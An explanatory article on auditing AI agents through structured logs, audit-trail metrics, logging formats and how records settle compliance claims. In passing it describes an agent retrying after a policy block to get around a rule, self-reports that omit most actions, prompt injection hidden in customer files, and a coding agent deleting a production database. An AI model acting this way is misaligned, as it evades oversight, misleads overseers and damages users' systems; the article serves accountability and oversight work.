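# Auditing AI systems through structured records of their actions

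## What an audit trail is and what an audit of an AI agent asks

An audit trail is a set of records from which someone can later reconstruct and judge what happened. Accountants used the term for paper ledgers, and computer security specialists adopted it for files that record who did what and when on a machine. The idea now also applies to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by choosing and taking actions through software tools. Agents send emails, change files, make payments and hand work to other agents, often with nobody watching, so anyone who judges their conduct afterwards usually has to rely on records.

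### One email and five questions

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to send a client a summary of the client's account. A language model on its own only produces text, so it acts by writing tool calls. A tool call is a request in a set format that names a piece of software and what it should do, such as read a particular file or send an email with an attachment to a particular address. A second program, the harness, runs the agent. It passes each tool call to the file system or the email program, returns the result to the model and waits for the next call. The harness usually also writes the log, the time-ordered record of events during the run.

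The agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts the email and sends it. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five questions for the auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

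To establish what happened, an auditor needs a record of each action and the steps that led to it. If an agent sent an email, for example, the record should include the tool calls that fetched the customer records, the search terms the agent used, and the data that came back. A log entry that notes a database query without its terms or results leaves out most of what the auditor needs.

Context covers what happened around the action. Nian and colleagues imagine that the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. If the log records only the successful send, it looks like the log of an uneventful run. When the log also includes the blocked attempt, the auditor has to consider whether the agent was trying to get around a rule.

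To decide whether the email broke a rule, the auditor needs the rule in writing and a log that records the details the rule depends on. "A person must approve every email that contains customer data" is checkable if the log notes approvals and marks customer data. If it does neither, the auditor should find the claim undecidable, meaning that the available records neither support nor contradict it. Zhao (2026) reaches verdicts on a similar email case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and two of the emails end up undecidable. A rule such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer" is harder to check because somebody has to interpret the email. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a machine can check, so it doesn't cover a good part of this recipient's complaint.

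The chain of responsibility may include the worker who set the task, the agent, a third-party add-on, the email tool, the outside service, and perhaps a colleague who clicked "approve". Logs tend to record the component that acted last better than they record whoever set it in motion. If anyone could have edited the log between the sending of the email and the complaint, none of the answers above is reliable, even if the record looks complete.

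The five questions come from Nian and colleagues, who write an audit verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c its context, ν the finding of compliance or violation, r the responsible party or chain, and σ the guarantee that protects the record. They argue that a verdict missing any of these is either incomplete or untrustworthy. This is a reasonable argument that all five are necessary, but it gives weaker support for their being sufficient, which they acknowledge they have not formally proved. For instance, none of the five covers the harm that followed. The email is an action, and the auditor has to find separate evidence of its outcome, such as a client leaving.

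### Where the audit trail comes from

*Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968), a guide for accountants facing their first computers, describes the paper audit trail as the documents, journals, ledgers and worksheets that let an auditor follow a transaction forward to a total or break a total back down into its transactions. Davis found the name a little misleading, since managers used the trail more than auditors did, mostly to answer everyday queries. The business needed these papers anyway, so nobody had to create a trail specially. With computers, a master file could hold the current balance and no history, and a list of transactions might require "a specific action at a recognizable cost". Davis thought other writers had exaggerated the change, but it was fairly clear that a trail would increasingly exist only where someone had decided to have one. The same is true of AI agents, since a harness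 logs what its programmers chose to log.

*Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's study by James P. Anderson Co. for a client with large computer installations, explains that audit trails originally served billing and other accounting functions. Security staff then tried to use them to catch intruders. The study found such trails "rarely complete" and warned that programmers with direct access could frequently reach database files without leaving a trace in the application's logs. By 1987 the US Defense Department formally required audit data detailed enough to trace an event to the individual or process that acted, or to the one on whose behalf it acted, according to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987). The provision for acting on another's behalf suits AI agents rather well, since an agent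 nearly always acts for somebody else.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the current official definition of an *audit trail* in its online glossary. One wording in the entry describes "a chronological record that reconstructs and examines the sequence of activities" around an operation. Another is better because it leaves the examining to a person and requires only that the record be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events. A heap of log files may not meet that requirement.

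### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and a system achieves it when an auditor can determine whether it followed the rules and who is responsible for any breach. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and gives access to enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A firm can spend heavily on auditing and still get little accountability if the system's auditability is poor.

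The 1987 guide uses "audit" for both recording and reviewing events. A later NIST bulletin, *Audit Trails* (1997), distinguishes the trail (a series of records) from auditing (a review of controls), and adds that trails make a system easier to audit. How much a trail helps depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer. For example, the bulletin suggests that an email program might log a message's sender, recipient and length. From that log, the auditor of the client's complaint could establish that the email was sent, but not what it said.

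Nian and colleagues' central thesis is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", which is nearly true by their definitions. They also claim that most agent systems deployed today do not allow confident answers about what happened, whether it complied and who was responsible. This second claim needs evidence, and they offer what they call proxy evidence, a scan of six open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings. Most of the findings were tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses make trustworthy records less likely, but they do not show that an audit of those projects would fail. The scan did not cover any commercial systems.

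### What auditing is not

Live monitoring follows a run while someone can still intervene. The 1997 bulletin calls this "real-time auditing", so the terms overlap in older writing. A monitor that stops the email prevents the disclosure, which an audit after the fact cannot do. Monitored runs still need a record that explains why an action was blocked, traces any action that went through, and identifies anyone who overrode a block. One piece of software can both monitor and record. Aegis, a firewall that Nian and colleagues describe and that some of them helped to build, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. The whole step added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is little compared with the seconds a model typically takes to respond.

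Observability tools, which engineers use for debugging, look even more like audit trails, because they too collect prompts, tool calls and timings. They help an engineer find out why a run went wrong, which doesn't require knowing who approved an action, what category of data it touched or whether anyone has edited the record since. An auditor often needs these details, and these tools may record none of them. Engineers also normally trust the people who built the log, while an auditor may have been called in because someone doesn't trust them.

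Testing before release shows what an agent does on tasks that a tester picked, or what its settings would allow. Zhao writes that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only the record of a run shows what it did. If the office agent had handled customer data correctly in 99 of 100 trial emails, that result would be useful to a buyer, but it would not show whether the agent mishandled the data in yesterday's email. Better training of the underlying model does not close this gap, because a deployed agent also depends on tools, outside services and human approvals that change after testing.

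An auditor can work only with the evidence that survives, and cannot add details that nobody recorded at the time.

### The plan, the log and the report

An agent can leave three accounts of the same work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes them in a study of 5,851 developer sessions with coding agents. The stated plan is what the agent says it will do, either in prose or through a task-list tool. The log is the sequence of tool calls it made. The self-report is its closing message to the user about what it did and what resulted.

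The office agent's plan might be "I'll summarise the account and email it to the client". The log might show four file reads, one query to an outside service and one email with two attachments. The self-report might be "I've emailed the summary to the client". That report is true, but the second attachment, which caused the trouble, appears only in the log.

The model writes the plan and the self-report, while the harness (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call it the scaffold) records each call as the model makes it. An auditor can therefore compare the agent's account with the harness's log. This matters because the self-reports in their study mentioned, on average, only about one action in eleven. The comparison is easier when the log consists of action records, entries that each describe one action in fixed, named fields that a machine can search and check.

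An auditor cannot count on having all three. The researchers could extract both a log and a plan from only 2,646 of the 5,851 sessions. In 535 sessions the agent left both a task list and a prose plan, and the two matched poorly, with an average agreement score of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers think this is because agents typically write the task list early, at the level of the user's request, and the prose plan later, after reading the code, for the next few steps. When an agent has left both, an auditor who reports that it departed from its plan should say which one.

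### Two senses of "self-reported"

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat the log as the reference, which is reasonable for their purpose of comparing an agent's account with a record the agent did not write. An outside auditor must also consider that the harness belongs to, or at least runs under the control of, the company whose agent is under review. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found that in all of them only the harness writes the record. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code, quoting file and line, and a model from a second vendor also found no independently checkable record in any of the sixteen. Human annotators re-judged a sample of the wider audit, but that sample did not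 include this finding.

"Self-reported" can therefore mean that the agent describes its own work or that the company keeps its own log. Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as one audited party, which is right from an outsider's position because both accounts come from the same side.

The agent's self-report and the company's log have different limits, though. A self-report can omit actions or describe them generously, and an auditor with a sound log can detect this. The log itself can be incomplete, however candid the agent is. Suppose the office agent sent two emails and the harness, through a bug or by design, recorded only one. If the agent's closing message also mentions only one, the report and log match, and neither a closer comparison nor a seal on the log will reveal the missing email. A seal can protect the log's integrity, which means that nobody has altered, removed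 or reordered entries since the harness wrote them, but it can't ensure completeness, which means that the harness recorded every relevant event.

To find the second email, the auditor needs an independent record, meaning a record of the same events kept by someone the audited party does not control. In the office case, the recipient has a copy of whatever arrived. Most of what an agent does leaves no such copy with anyone else. When the agent opened the customer records, the only trace may have been in its own log.

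## What a structured record of an action contains

When the harness's log is the only trace of an action, an auditor can learn only what the log's fields record. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose eight fields for every action an agent takes. Their prototype intercepts each tool call and fills in these fields, which cover the action from the model's proposal to the resulting changes.

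### One email in eight fields

The table shows how the recorder might describe the office agent's email to the client. The field names come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, and the values are fictional. Several fields contain a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file or program. The hash changes if the contents change.

| Field | What the record holds | Question it helps to answer |
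|---|---|---|
| Intent | Send email to the client's address; attach summary.pdf and notes.xlsx | What did the model propose? |
| Policy evaluation | Rule "customer data needs approval", version 12; verdict: escalate | Which rule applied, and with what result? |
| Human approval | M. Okafor, 14:02; prompt shown: "Send account summary to client?" | Who allowed it, and what did they see? |
| Execution | Email program called with the client's address, summary.pdf and notes.xlsx | What actually ran? |
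| Effects | Mail server accepted the message; no error | What changed? |
| Context provenance | Four customer files and one outside query result, each with a hash; live environment | What had the agent read, and where was it working? |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, the email tool and one add-on | Which software ran? |
| Delegation provenance | Empty | Which other agent asked for this, and with what authority? |

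Intent is the tool call as the model proposed it, and execution is the call that reached the email program. The two match when all goes well, but software in between can change a call, for instance by removing an attachment or filling in a default address. An auditor who finds a difference knows to examine that software before blaming the model.

The policy field lists each rule that the software checked, the verdict (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the policy in force. Companies edit their rules, so without the version an auditor could judge an action by a rule written after it.

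The approval field includes the prompt that the approver saw. In this example, the prompt mentioned the summary but not the second attachment. A log with only "approved: yes" would make the colleague look responsible for a disclosure that nobody had shown them. In real deployments, Bindschaedler and colleagues would also want a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the action, because a name in a text field is weak evidence that the person approved it.

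The effects field records the result of the action, which may be a value, a change in stored data, a response from an outside service or an error. It should not include the agent's interpretation of that result. It also records nothing beyond the tool's reply, which in this example is the mail server's acceptance of the message.

Context provenance lists the documents and earlier tool results that the agent used, and the environment it worked in. The hashes help with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the agent in material it will read. If one of the customer files contained such an instruction and someone has since removed it, the old hash will no longer match the current file. How serious an action was can depend on the environment. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database (one in live use), which was much more serious than deleting a test copy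 would have been.

Code provenance identifies the exact versions of the agent software, tools and add-ons. If a security team later discovers that an add-on was malicious, it can search for every action the agent took with that add-on loaded. When one agent hands work to another, delegation provenance records the requesting agent, a pointer to the matching entry in that agent's log, and how much authority the request carried. If the agents belong to different companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues would add a signed token so that an outsider can check that the requesting company authorised the action.

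The delegation field is empty here because a person set the task. None of the schema's eight fields is meant to record the office worker who asked for the email or the wording of the request, so an auditor can't tell from this record whether the worker asked for both attachments. Nian and colleagues, by contrast, trace responsibility back to the user.

Each record also covers only one attempt, so a blocked earlier version of the email would need its own record, with a verdict of "deny". None of the eight fields can establish that the record is trustworthy, so the recorder relies on hashes that link each entry to the previous one.

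### Five dimensions and their metrics

The eight fields specify what to record for each action, but an auditor also needs a way to judge how good a particular log is. Nian and colleagues turn their five audit questions into five properties, called dimensions, with two metrics each.

| Dimension | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Record fidelity: average share of the needed fields kept for each recorded action |
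| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the record captures | Gap burden: amount of work, in steps or time, in the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that the record can decide either way | Delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with the whole chain of responsibility | Average length of the chain that the record preserves |
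| Evidence integrity | Four-level scale of protection against changes | Time needed to verify the record |

The second metric often shows differences that the first one hides. Two logs might each capture 90% of phases (stretches of one kind of work, such as a retry or a wait for approval), while one misses a single step and the other misses 1,000. Similarly, if responsibility for the email runs from the email tool to the agent to the office worker, a log might identify only the tool and the agent. The action then adds nothing to the share of complete chains, but the average length includes the two links that the log recorded.

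To count as auditable under this framework, a run must meet a threshold on each of seven of the ten metrics. Nian and colleagues leave out detection delay, chain length and verification time because they affect how slow or costly an audit is, but not whether it is possible. Each deployment chooses its own thresholds, with no guidance on how to choose them, so two companies could both call their agents auditable by very different standards. Nian and colleagues also haven't measured all five dimensions on any one deployed system.

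### Coverage and fidelity

The two metrics for action recoverability are easy to confuse, and a log can do well on one and badly on the other. In symbols:

ACR = (relevant actions with at least one field in the record) ÷ (all relevant actions)

RF = the average, over recorded actions, of (needed fields kept ÷ needed fields)

The office agent's run had six relevant actions: four file reads, one query to an outside service and one email. Suppose an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each action, which are the tool, its arguments, the result and the time. Log A covers all six actions but records only the tool and the time. Log B records all four fields for the query and the email but omits the file reads. Log C contains everything in log B, plus the tool and the time for each file read.

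| Log | Coverage (ACR) | Fidelity (RF) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6/6 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| B | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| C | 6/6 = 1.00 | (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6 = 0.67 |

For the client's complaint, log B is better than log A despite log B's poor coverage, because it lists the attachments. Log A shows only that the agent used the email tool at a certain time. Log C contains everything in log B and more, but its fidelity is lower because fidelity ignores actions missing from the log. A company could raise its fidelity score by deleting its least detailed entries, so it makes little sense to quote either fidelity or coverage without the other.

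Someone has to decide which actions are relevant and which fields an auditor needs. Coverage is a fraction whose denominator counts every relevant action, including any that the log missed, so nobody can compute it from the log alone. A tester can watch everything the agent does during a test, but a real audit needs another source of information about the agent's actions.

### What structure buys

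Named fields let a program search records precisely. For example, an investigator can request every action in the live environment that a rule escalated and a particular person approved. With free text, the investigator has to guess which words the programmers used and then read through the results.

Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial agent logs, planted failures in them, and compared text search on plain logs with queries on structured fields. They measured precision, the share of returned entries that are correct. In a scenario about prompt injection, a text search for the policy check on a destructive command returned 79 entries, of which one was correct, for a precision of 0.013. A text search to find out whether an agent had delegated the destructive action returned all 13 delegation events, again with one correct, for a precision of 0.077. The structured queries had a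 precision of 1.0 on both tasks and missed no correct entries on any of the scenario's five questions.

The first comparison is somewhat biased toward structure, because the structured query named the exact rule while the text search looked for any entry containing "policy_eval" or "guardrail". A text search for the rule's name might have done much better. The delegation result is more convincing because answering that question requires following a pointer from one entry to another, which a keyword search can't do. In the same scenario, text search on the plain logs could not reconstruct the chain of events.

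The gap between text search and the structured query was much smaller in a second scenario, where an agent acted on the wrong environment. Text search for "staging" returned two entries, while the structured query returned only the relevant one. In a third scenario, a dispute between two organisations, the plain logs were enough to establish what had happened, but an outsider had no neutral way to verify it.

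All these workloads were synthetic. The researchers also wrote the queries themselves, ran each scenario once and compared their system with plain logging instead of a mature audit product. They warn that the gains partly reflect the query software. The ratio of 1.0 to 0.013 is therefore a poor guide to what an investigator would gain in a real incident, though the advantage on linked events seems likely to remain.

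A structured entry was still small at 476 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain one. It was faster to write, with a median of 6.0 microseconds against 20.3 for the plain entry. However, the researchers had changed the encoding as well as the fields, so the structure may not explain the difference in speed.

The test of the recorder's speed used real data from five runs of a coding agent, with 38 events in all. None of those events was an approval or a delegation, so some of the eight fields would stay empty on logs like these, however good the schema was.

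### Recording at the moment of execution

Someone has to record the values before they are lost, because the wording of an approval prompt or the contents of a file may change within days.

Aegis, the firewall that Nian and colleagues describe, extracts the text in each call's arguments, scans it for signs of danger and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and records the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median overhead was 8.3 milliseconds, with at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 for 99%. These figures exclude the time a person takes to approve a held call, which could be hours. In separate tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had assembled and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

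Writing the record is probably a small part of that overhead. The full version of the Flight Recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, less than a hundredth of the Aegis figure. The comparison is rough because the tests used different software and workloads, but the Aegis figure includes a round trip to a policy service, which very likely accounts for most of the delay. Both groups measured their own tools, so the true figures could be higher, but even a delay several times longer would be a weak reason not to keep records.

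The timing of a record also affects what it can prove. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The August revision adds a compulsory field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. If an agent refuses an action, the record must come first, because a later entry doesn't show that anyone enforced the refusal. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the agent needs two records, one for the authorisation and one for the result. If the office agent crashed halfway through, the auditor would find an authorisation with no result and know to check whether the email went out.

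In a record written before an action, an outcome of "success" means that the action had permission to proceed, whereas in one written afterwards it means that the action worked. An auditor who searched for successful payments without checking the timing field would therefore count permitted payments as completed ones.

If nobody kept a usable record, an auditor may still be able to recover a little information. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so that an auditor with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. When all the agents' identifiers were removed, it named the correct agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, though other methods reached at most 4.2%. The method works only if someone adds the signal in advance, and it can't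 supply a missing approval or show whether anyone broke a rule.

### Whether agent projects keep such records

Projects may not record actions even when doing so adds little overhead, and Nian and colleagues did not directly measure how many do. They rely instead on a scan of six open-source projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, CodeAct, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and Generative Agents. Agent Audit, a program that some of the researchers wrote, analysed the projects' code without running it. It reported 617 security findings, rated 269 of them as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of the 617 findings were unchecked tool inputs.

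They argue that a system must be secure before it can be audited. In their view, a system can't produce trustworthy action records if it doesn't check its tools' inputs, and it can't support attribution if its agents don't authenticate each other. The point about authentication is persuasive, because an agent that can't tell who sent it a request can't identify the sender in its log. The point about inputs seems too strong. If a hidden instruction tricks the office agent into attaching the wrong file, a good recorder will still log that attachment accurately. A tool can also check every input carefully and keep no log. The flaws do matter, because an attacker who exploits one might then alter the records, but the scan didn't test for that.

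The count of 617 for the six projects is also best read as a number of warnings, because many may be false positives. A later version of Agent Audit produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Automatic triage classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. It confirmed 31 of the rest and left 34 for a person to review. The false positive rate could be quite different for the six projects.

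A direct test would run each agent on a known task and compute coverage and fidelity from its log. Predicting gaps in both from the code would take less work, but Nian and colleagues list this as an open problem. In the meantime, they suggest that developers publish a short card with one answer for each dimension and one on what happens when logs go missing. In their sample card for Aegis, they acknowledge that it doesn't cover delegation chains and has no built-in way to recover lost logs. If more developers disclosed such limitations, buyers would learn a good deal without any scan.

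### Whether the agent's reasoning belongs in the record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but the Flight Recorder deliberately leaves this reasoning out. Bindschaedler and colleagues give three reasons. Reasoning text varies between model providers and versions, so it is an unstable record. It also raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it.

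These objections are practical, and none of them is that the reasoning would be useless to an investigator. International guidance for agent developers, published in July 2026, recommends logging the reasoning alongside inputs, tool calls and results. Under the guidance, a log should show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions, so that authorised people can reconstruct those decisions as well as the agent's actions. Google's approach to agent security also includes logging intermediate reasoning steps where feasible.

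In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) also argues that compliance, debugging and trust all require a record of why the agent decided to act. Yu describes a reusable design for agent audit trails, but before an ordinary action, the sample code stores only the time, the session, the function's name and the fact that the function is about to run. It records neither arguments nor reasoning. The code is only a sketch, but it shows how easily an implementation can omit the reasons that the design is meant to record.

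The agent's reasoning for the second attachment might read "the client will probably want the notes too", which would be a lapse of judgement, or it might repeat an instruction that someone had hidden in a customer file, which would be an attack. Context provenance narrows the search for the cause by listing the files that the agent read, but it can't show which of them influenced the decision.

Reasoning is the model's own account, so an auditor should treat it like a stated plan or a self-report and check it against the log. By late 2026, researchers had found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a reasoning log may miss more of what led to an action.

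Sharif proposes a compromise in which the record can include a hash of the reasoning. An auditor could use the hash to confirm that a transcript someone supplies later is the original, but couldn't read the reasoning from the record. This works only if somebody keeps the transcript. Where contracts allow, it is probably better to store the reasoning separately, with tighter access, and link it to the action record. Investigators could then consult it when looking for the agent's motive, but no finding about what the agent did would depend on it.

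### The formats on offer

Auditors who deal with many companies' agents would benefit from a shared format, and several are available. These formats differ most in how they handle an action's arguments, which are often the most informative and most sensitive part of a record.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to a model and still have the status "development". Every entry must name the operation and the provider. The fields for messages, which include the model's tool calls and their arguments, are opt-in, and the documentation warns that they are likely to contain personal data. With those fields off, the entry for the office agent's email could show which model the agent used and how much text went in and out, but not the recipient or the attachment. OpenTelemetry also defines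 a separate field for tool call parameters, so a team that wants to keep arguments has a standard place for them.

An agent's authorisation is harder to record in this format, as TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an article in a company magazine, explains. The conventions have fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, but they don't address who authorised it to act or within what limits.

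Sharif goes further on privacy by barring raw inputs and outputs from the record. Each entry has twelve required fields, including the time, the agent, the session, the type of action and the outcome. For a tool call, the record must also name the tool and include a hash of its parameters. An auditor who obtains an exact copy of the parameters elsewhere can check it against the hash. The auditor can't learn from the record alone whom the agent emailed or what it attached.

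Under Sharif's draft, a company that needs the raw data must keep it in a separate system, linked by record number. Bindschaedler and colleagues also split the data in their Flight Recorder. The log holds the tool name, the time and a hash, while the eight fields sit in a separate store that the company can encrypt. An auditor looking into three actions out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three alone. The designs are similar, but the Flight Recorder includes the second store as part of the system, whereas a company could follow every rule in Sharif's draft without keeping the arguments anywhere.

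| Format | Arguments of a tool call | People's part in the action | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Kept in full in a separate store | Approver, prompt shown and time | Research prototype |
| OpenTelemetry | Fields exist; message contents are opt-in | Nothing on who authorised the agent | In development |
| Sharif | Hash only | Optional field for a person's override, preferably under a pseudonym | Individual draft |

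Sharif's proposal is an individual draft, which has little formal standing. The IETF's page for the March version lists no publication stream, which means the proposal was not yet on a path to becoming a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire after six months at most.

One IETF draft proposes an architecture that links intent, delegation, authorisation and execution across separate records. That might provide a place for the office worker's request, which has no place in the eight-field schema. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so that an agent can't forge its own trail. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a signed format into which software can translate the records of several existing agents. An auditor then wouldn't have to learn each vendor's layout, but the translated record would still lack an attachment's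 name if the original log never stored it.

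## When records can settle a claim about an agent

Whether a missing attachment name matters depends on the claim an auditor is checking. The auditor doesn't need the name to check that "the agent sent fewer than 100 emails in March", but can't check that "a person approved every document that left the firm" without knowing which documents left. Zhao therefore starts with the claim and asks what it has to specify before anyone opens a log.

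### What a checkable claim specifies

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and the decision rule for reaching a finding from those records. The auditor must be able to obtain the records. The claim must name who writes each record, because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

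The operator and the auditor have to agree on the decision rule before they read the records. Otherwise, a firm that finds an email with no formal approval could then decide that a click in a chat window counts as formal approval.

Much of this is ordinary audit practice. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than past financial accounts, a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Zhao borrows that structure but leaves out sampling, auditor independence and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), so a finding under this scheme is not a professional audit opinion.

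Records cannot settle the claim "Our agent is safe" because it refers to no policy that defines "safe", does not specify which actions or period it covers, and gives no way to tell which records would count for or against it. Even with perfect logs of everything the agent did, two auditors could reasonably disagree about what to look for.

A company might support its claim with a test score, but the score needs to be checked as carefully as the claim. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark that scores methods for spotting agents whose settings allow them more access than their task needs. On 1,187 configurations from six sources, a set of five rules had an overall F1 of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every configuration. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it.) On two of the six sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. A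 buyer who is told "our tool catches over-privileged agents" should ask which version the company tested, on what data, and against what baseline.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Most claims that interest an auditor are universal, such as "every email the agent sent in March met the policy". Zhao allows three findings for such claims.

Records contradict a claim when they establish that an authentic action within the claim's scope broke the policy. If the breach is the absence of something, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether the approval was never given or was given but is missing from the record.

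A claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and each of those actions met the policy. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. Nian and colleagues apply a similar test to single actions. Single actions are easier to judge because a verdict on one email, for example, doesn't depend on whether the agent sent others.

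*Operational Identity* (2026) concerns audits of whether software follows its declared rules for treating two things as the same. It gives an "undecidable" verdict the same standing as no examination at all, rather than treating it as a mild pass. Privacy, security and trade secrets often produce such verdicts, so a company that reported them together with its passes could make a system that nobody can examine look compliant.

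The idea of a third finding, that the records do not settle the claim, is older than AI agents. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treat an incomplete log as one in which each basic fact is true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy, which contains only the conditions it could not settle. They proved that any fuller version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one. An auditor can therefore set aside what the first check settled and look only for the missing facts.

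### One missing field

A fact may be unknown because of an accident, such as a corrupted file, or because of the log's design. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule requires a certain field, and no entry that could bear on the rule contains that field, then the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds. This is because an auditor needs to find every required field somewhere among the relevant entries to decide the rule, and combining entries can't produce a field that none of them has.

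Suppose the office agent's log gives the time, recipient and attachments of 10,000 emails, but has no field for the approver. An auditor can check whether the agent followed a ban on emails after 6 p.m., but not whether a person approved each email, whether the approver was someone other than the worker who set the task, or whether only managers approved emails with customer data. Another million entries in the same format wouldn't help, because all three checks require the missing field.

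Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result, and it is slightly too strong as stated. If a rule requires every attachment to be encrypted and every email to have an approver, a log showing an unencrypted attachment is enough to establish that the agent broke the rule, even if the approver field is missing. Under their proof, the rule is still undecidable, because a rule counts as decidable only when all its fields are present. In the scheme of Garg and colleagues, facts can be true, false or unknown, and one false condition is enough to make the whole rule false. The result is safest for rules whose answer always depends on the missing field.

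A field can also be present but useless. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty variants of three made-up decision records, each variant with a single planted defect. An automatic format check rejected every variant with a required field deleted but accepted all the others, including one whose claim, rule, scope and limits were blank. Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms explained, under the EU's Digital Services Act, why they had restricted something. At least 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked the coding, but it suggests that an auditor can be unable to tell why a policy applied even when every log entry has a "policy" field.

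### The March emails

Zhao illustrates the three findings with an invented example of a firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao wrote the records to teach the method, and nobody ran an agent to produce them.

The firm's statement doesn't specify a policy version, period or set of records, so it must be rewritten before it can be audited. The auditable version states that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must be covered by a grant, a permission that a separate program, the authorisation server, issues and records. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. One grant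 may list several documents for the same recipient.

The new claim is narrower than the old one because it covers only emails with attachments and allows a person to approve them in batches. If the firm passed an audit of the new claim but kept advertising the old one, it would be claiming more than the auditor had checked.

Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log. The authorisation server writes the grant log, which the firm's identity team exports. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs each delivery and computes the hash of each attachment. The case has five evidence states, A to E.

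| State | Agent's log | Authorisation server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: settings only | Not yet examined | Not yet examined | Not yet examined | March claim undecidable |
| B: email tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | A person approved g-5531 for this recipient and attachment | Delivery to this recipient; hash matches | Email met P-7 |
| C: email tx-23 | A click in the chat interface; no grant | Complete log with no matching grant | Delivery to an external address; hash matches | Email broke P-7; March claim contradicted |
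| D: email tx-31 | No grant and no correlation identifier | Log for that hour lost | Logs deliveries, not approvals | Email undecidable |
| E: a fourth email | No entry, though the log's signature is valid | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Email undecidable |

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. These let the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and they include an approval step. The broad permission may deserve its own finding, but the auditor can't tell from the settings whether the agent sent anything in March or whether anyone used the approval step.

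In State B, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. Three records with different writers show the same recipient and attachment, so the auditor can be confident about this email. The auditor cannot settle the March claim until they have matched each of the other deliveries to a grant.

In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log has a user's click in the chat interface but no grant, and the server's log has no matching grant. This one email contradicts the March claim if the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant. P-7 lets people approve documents in advance, so that period could start well before 6 March. If any hour of it were missing from the log, a grant might have been issued in that hour, and the finding would revert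 to undecidable.

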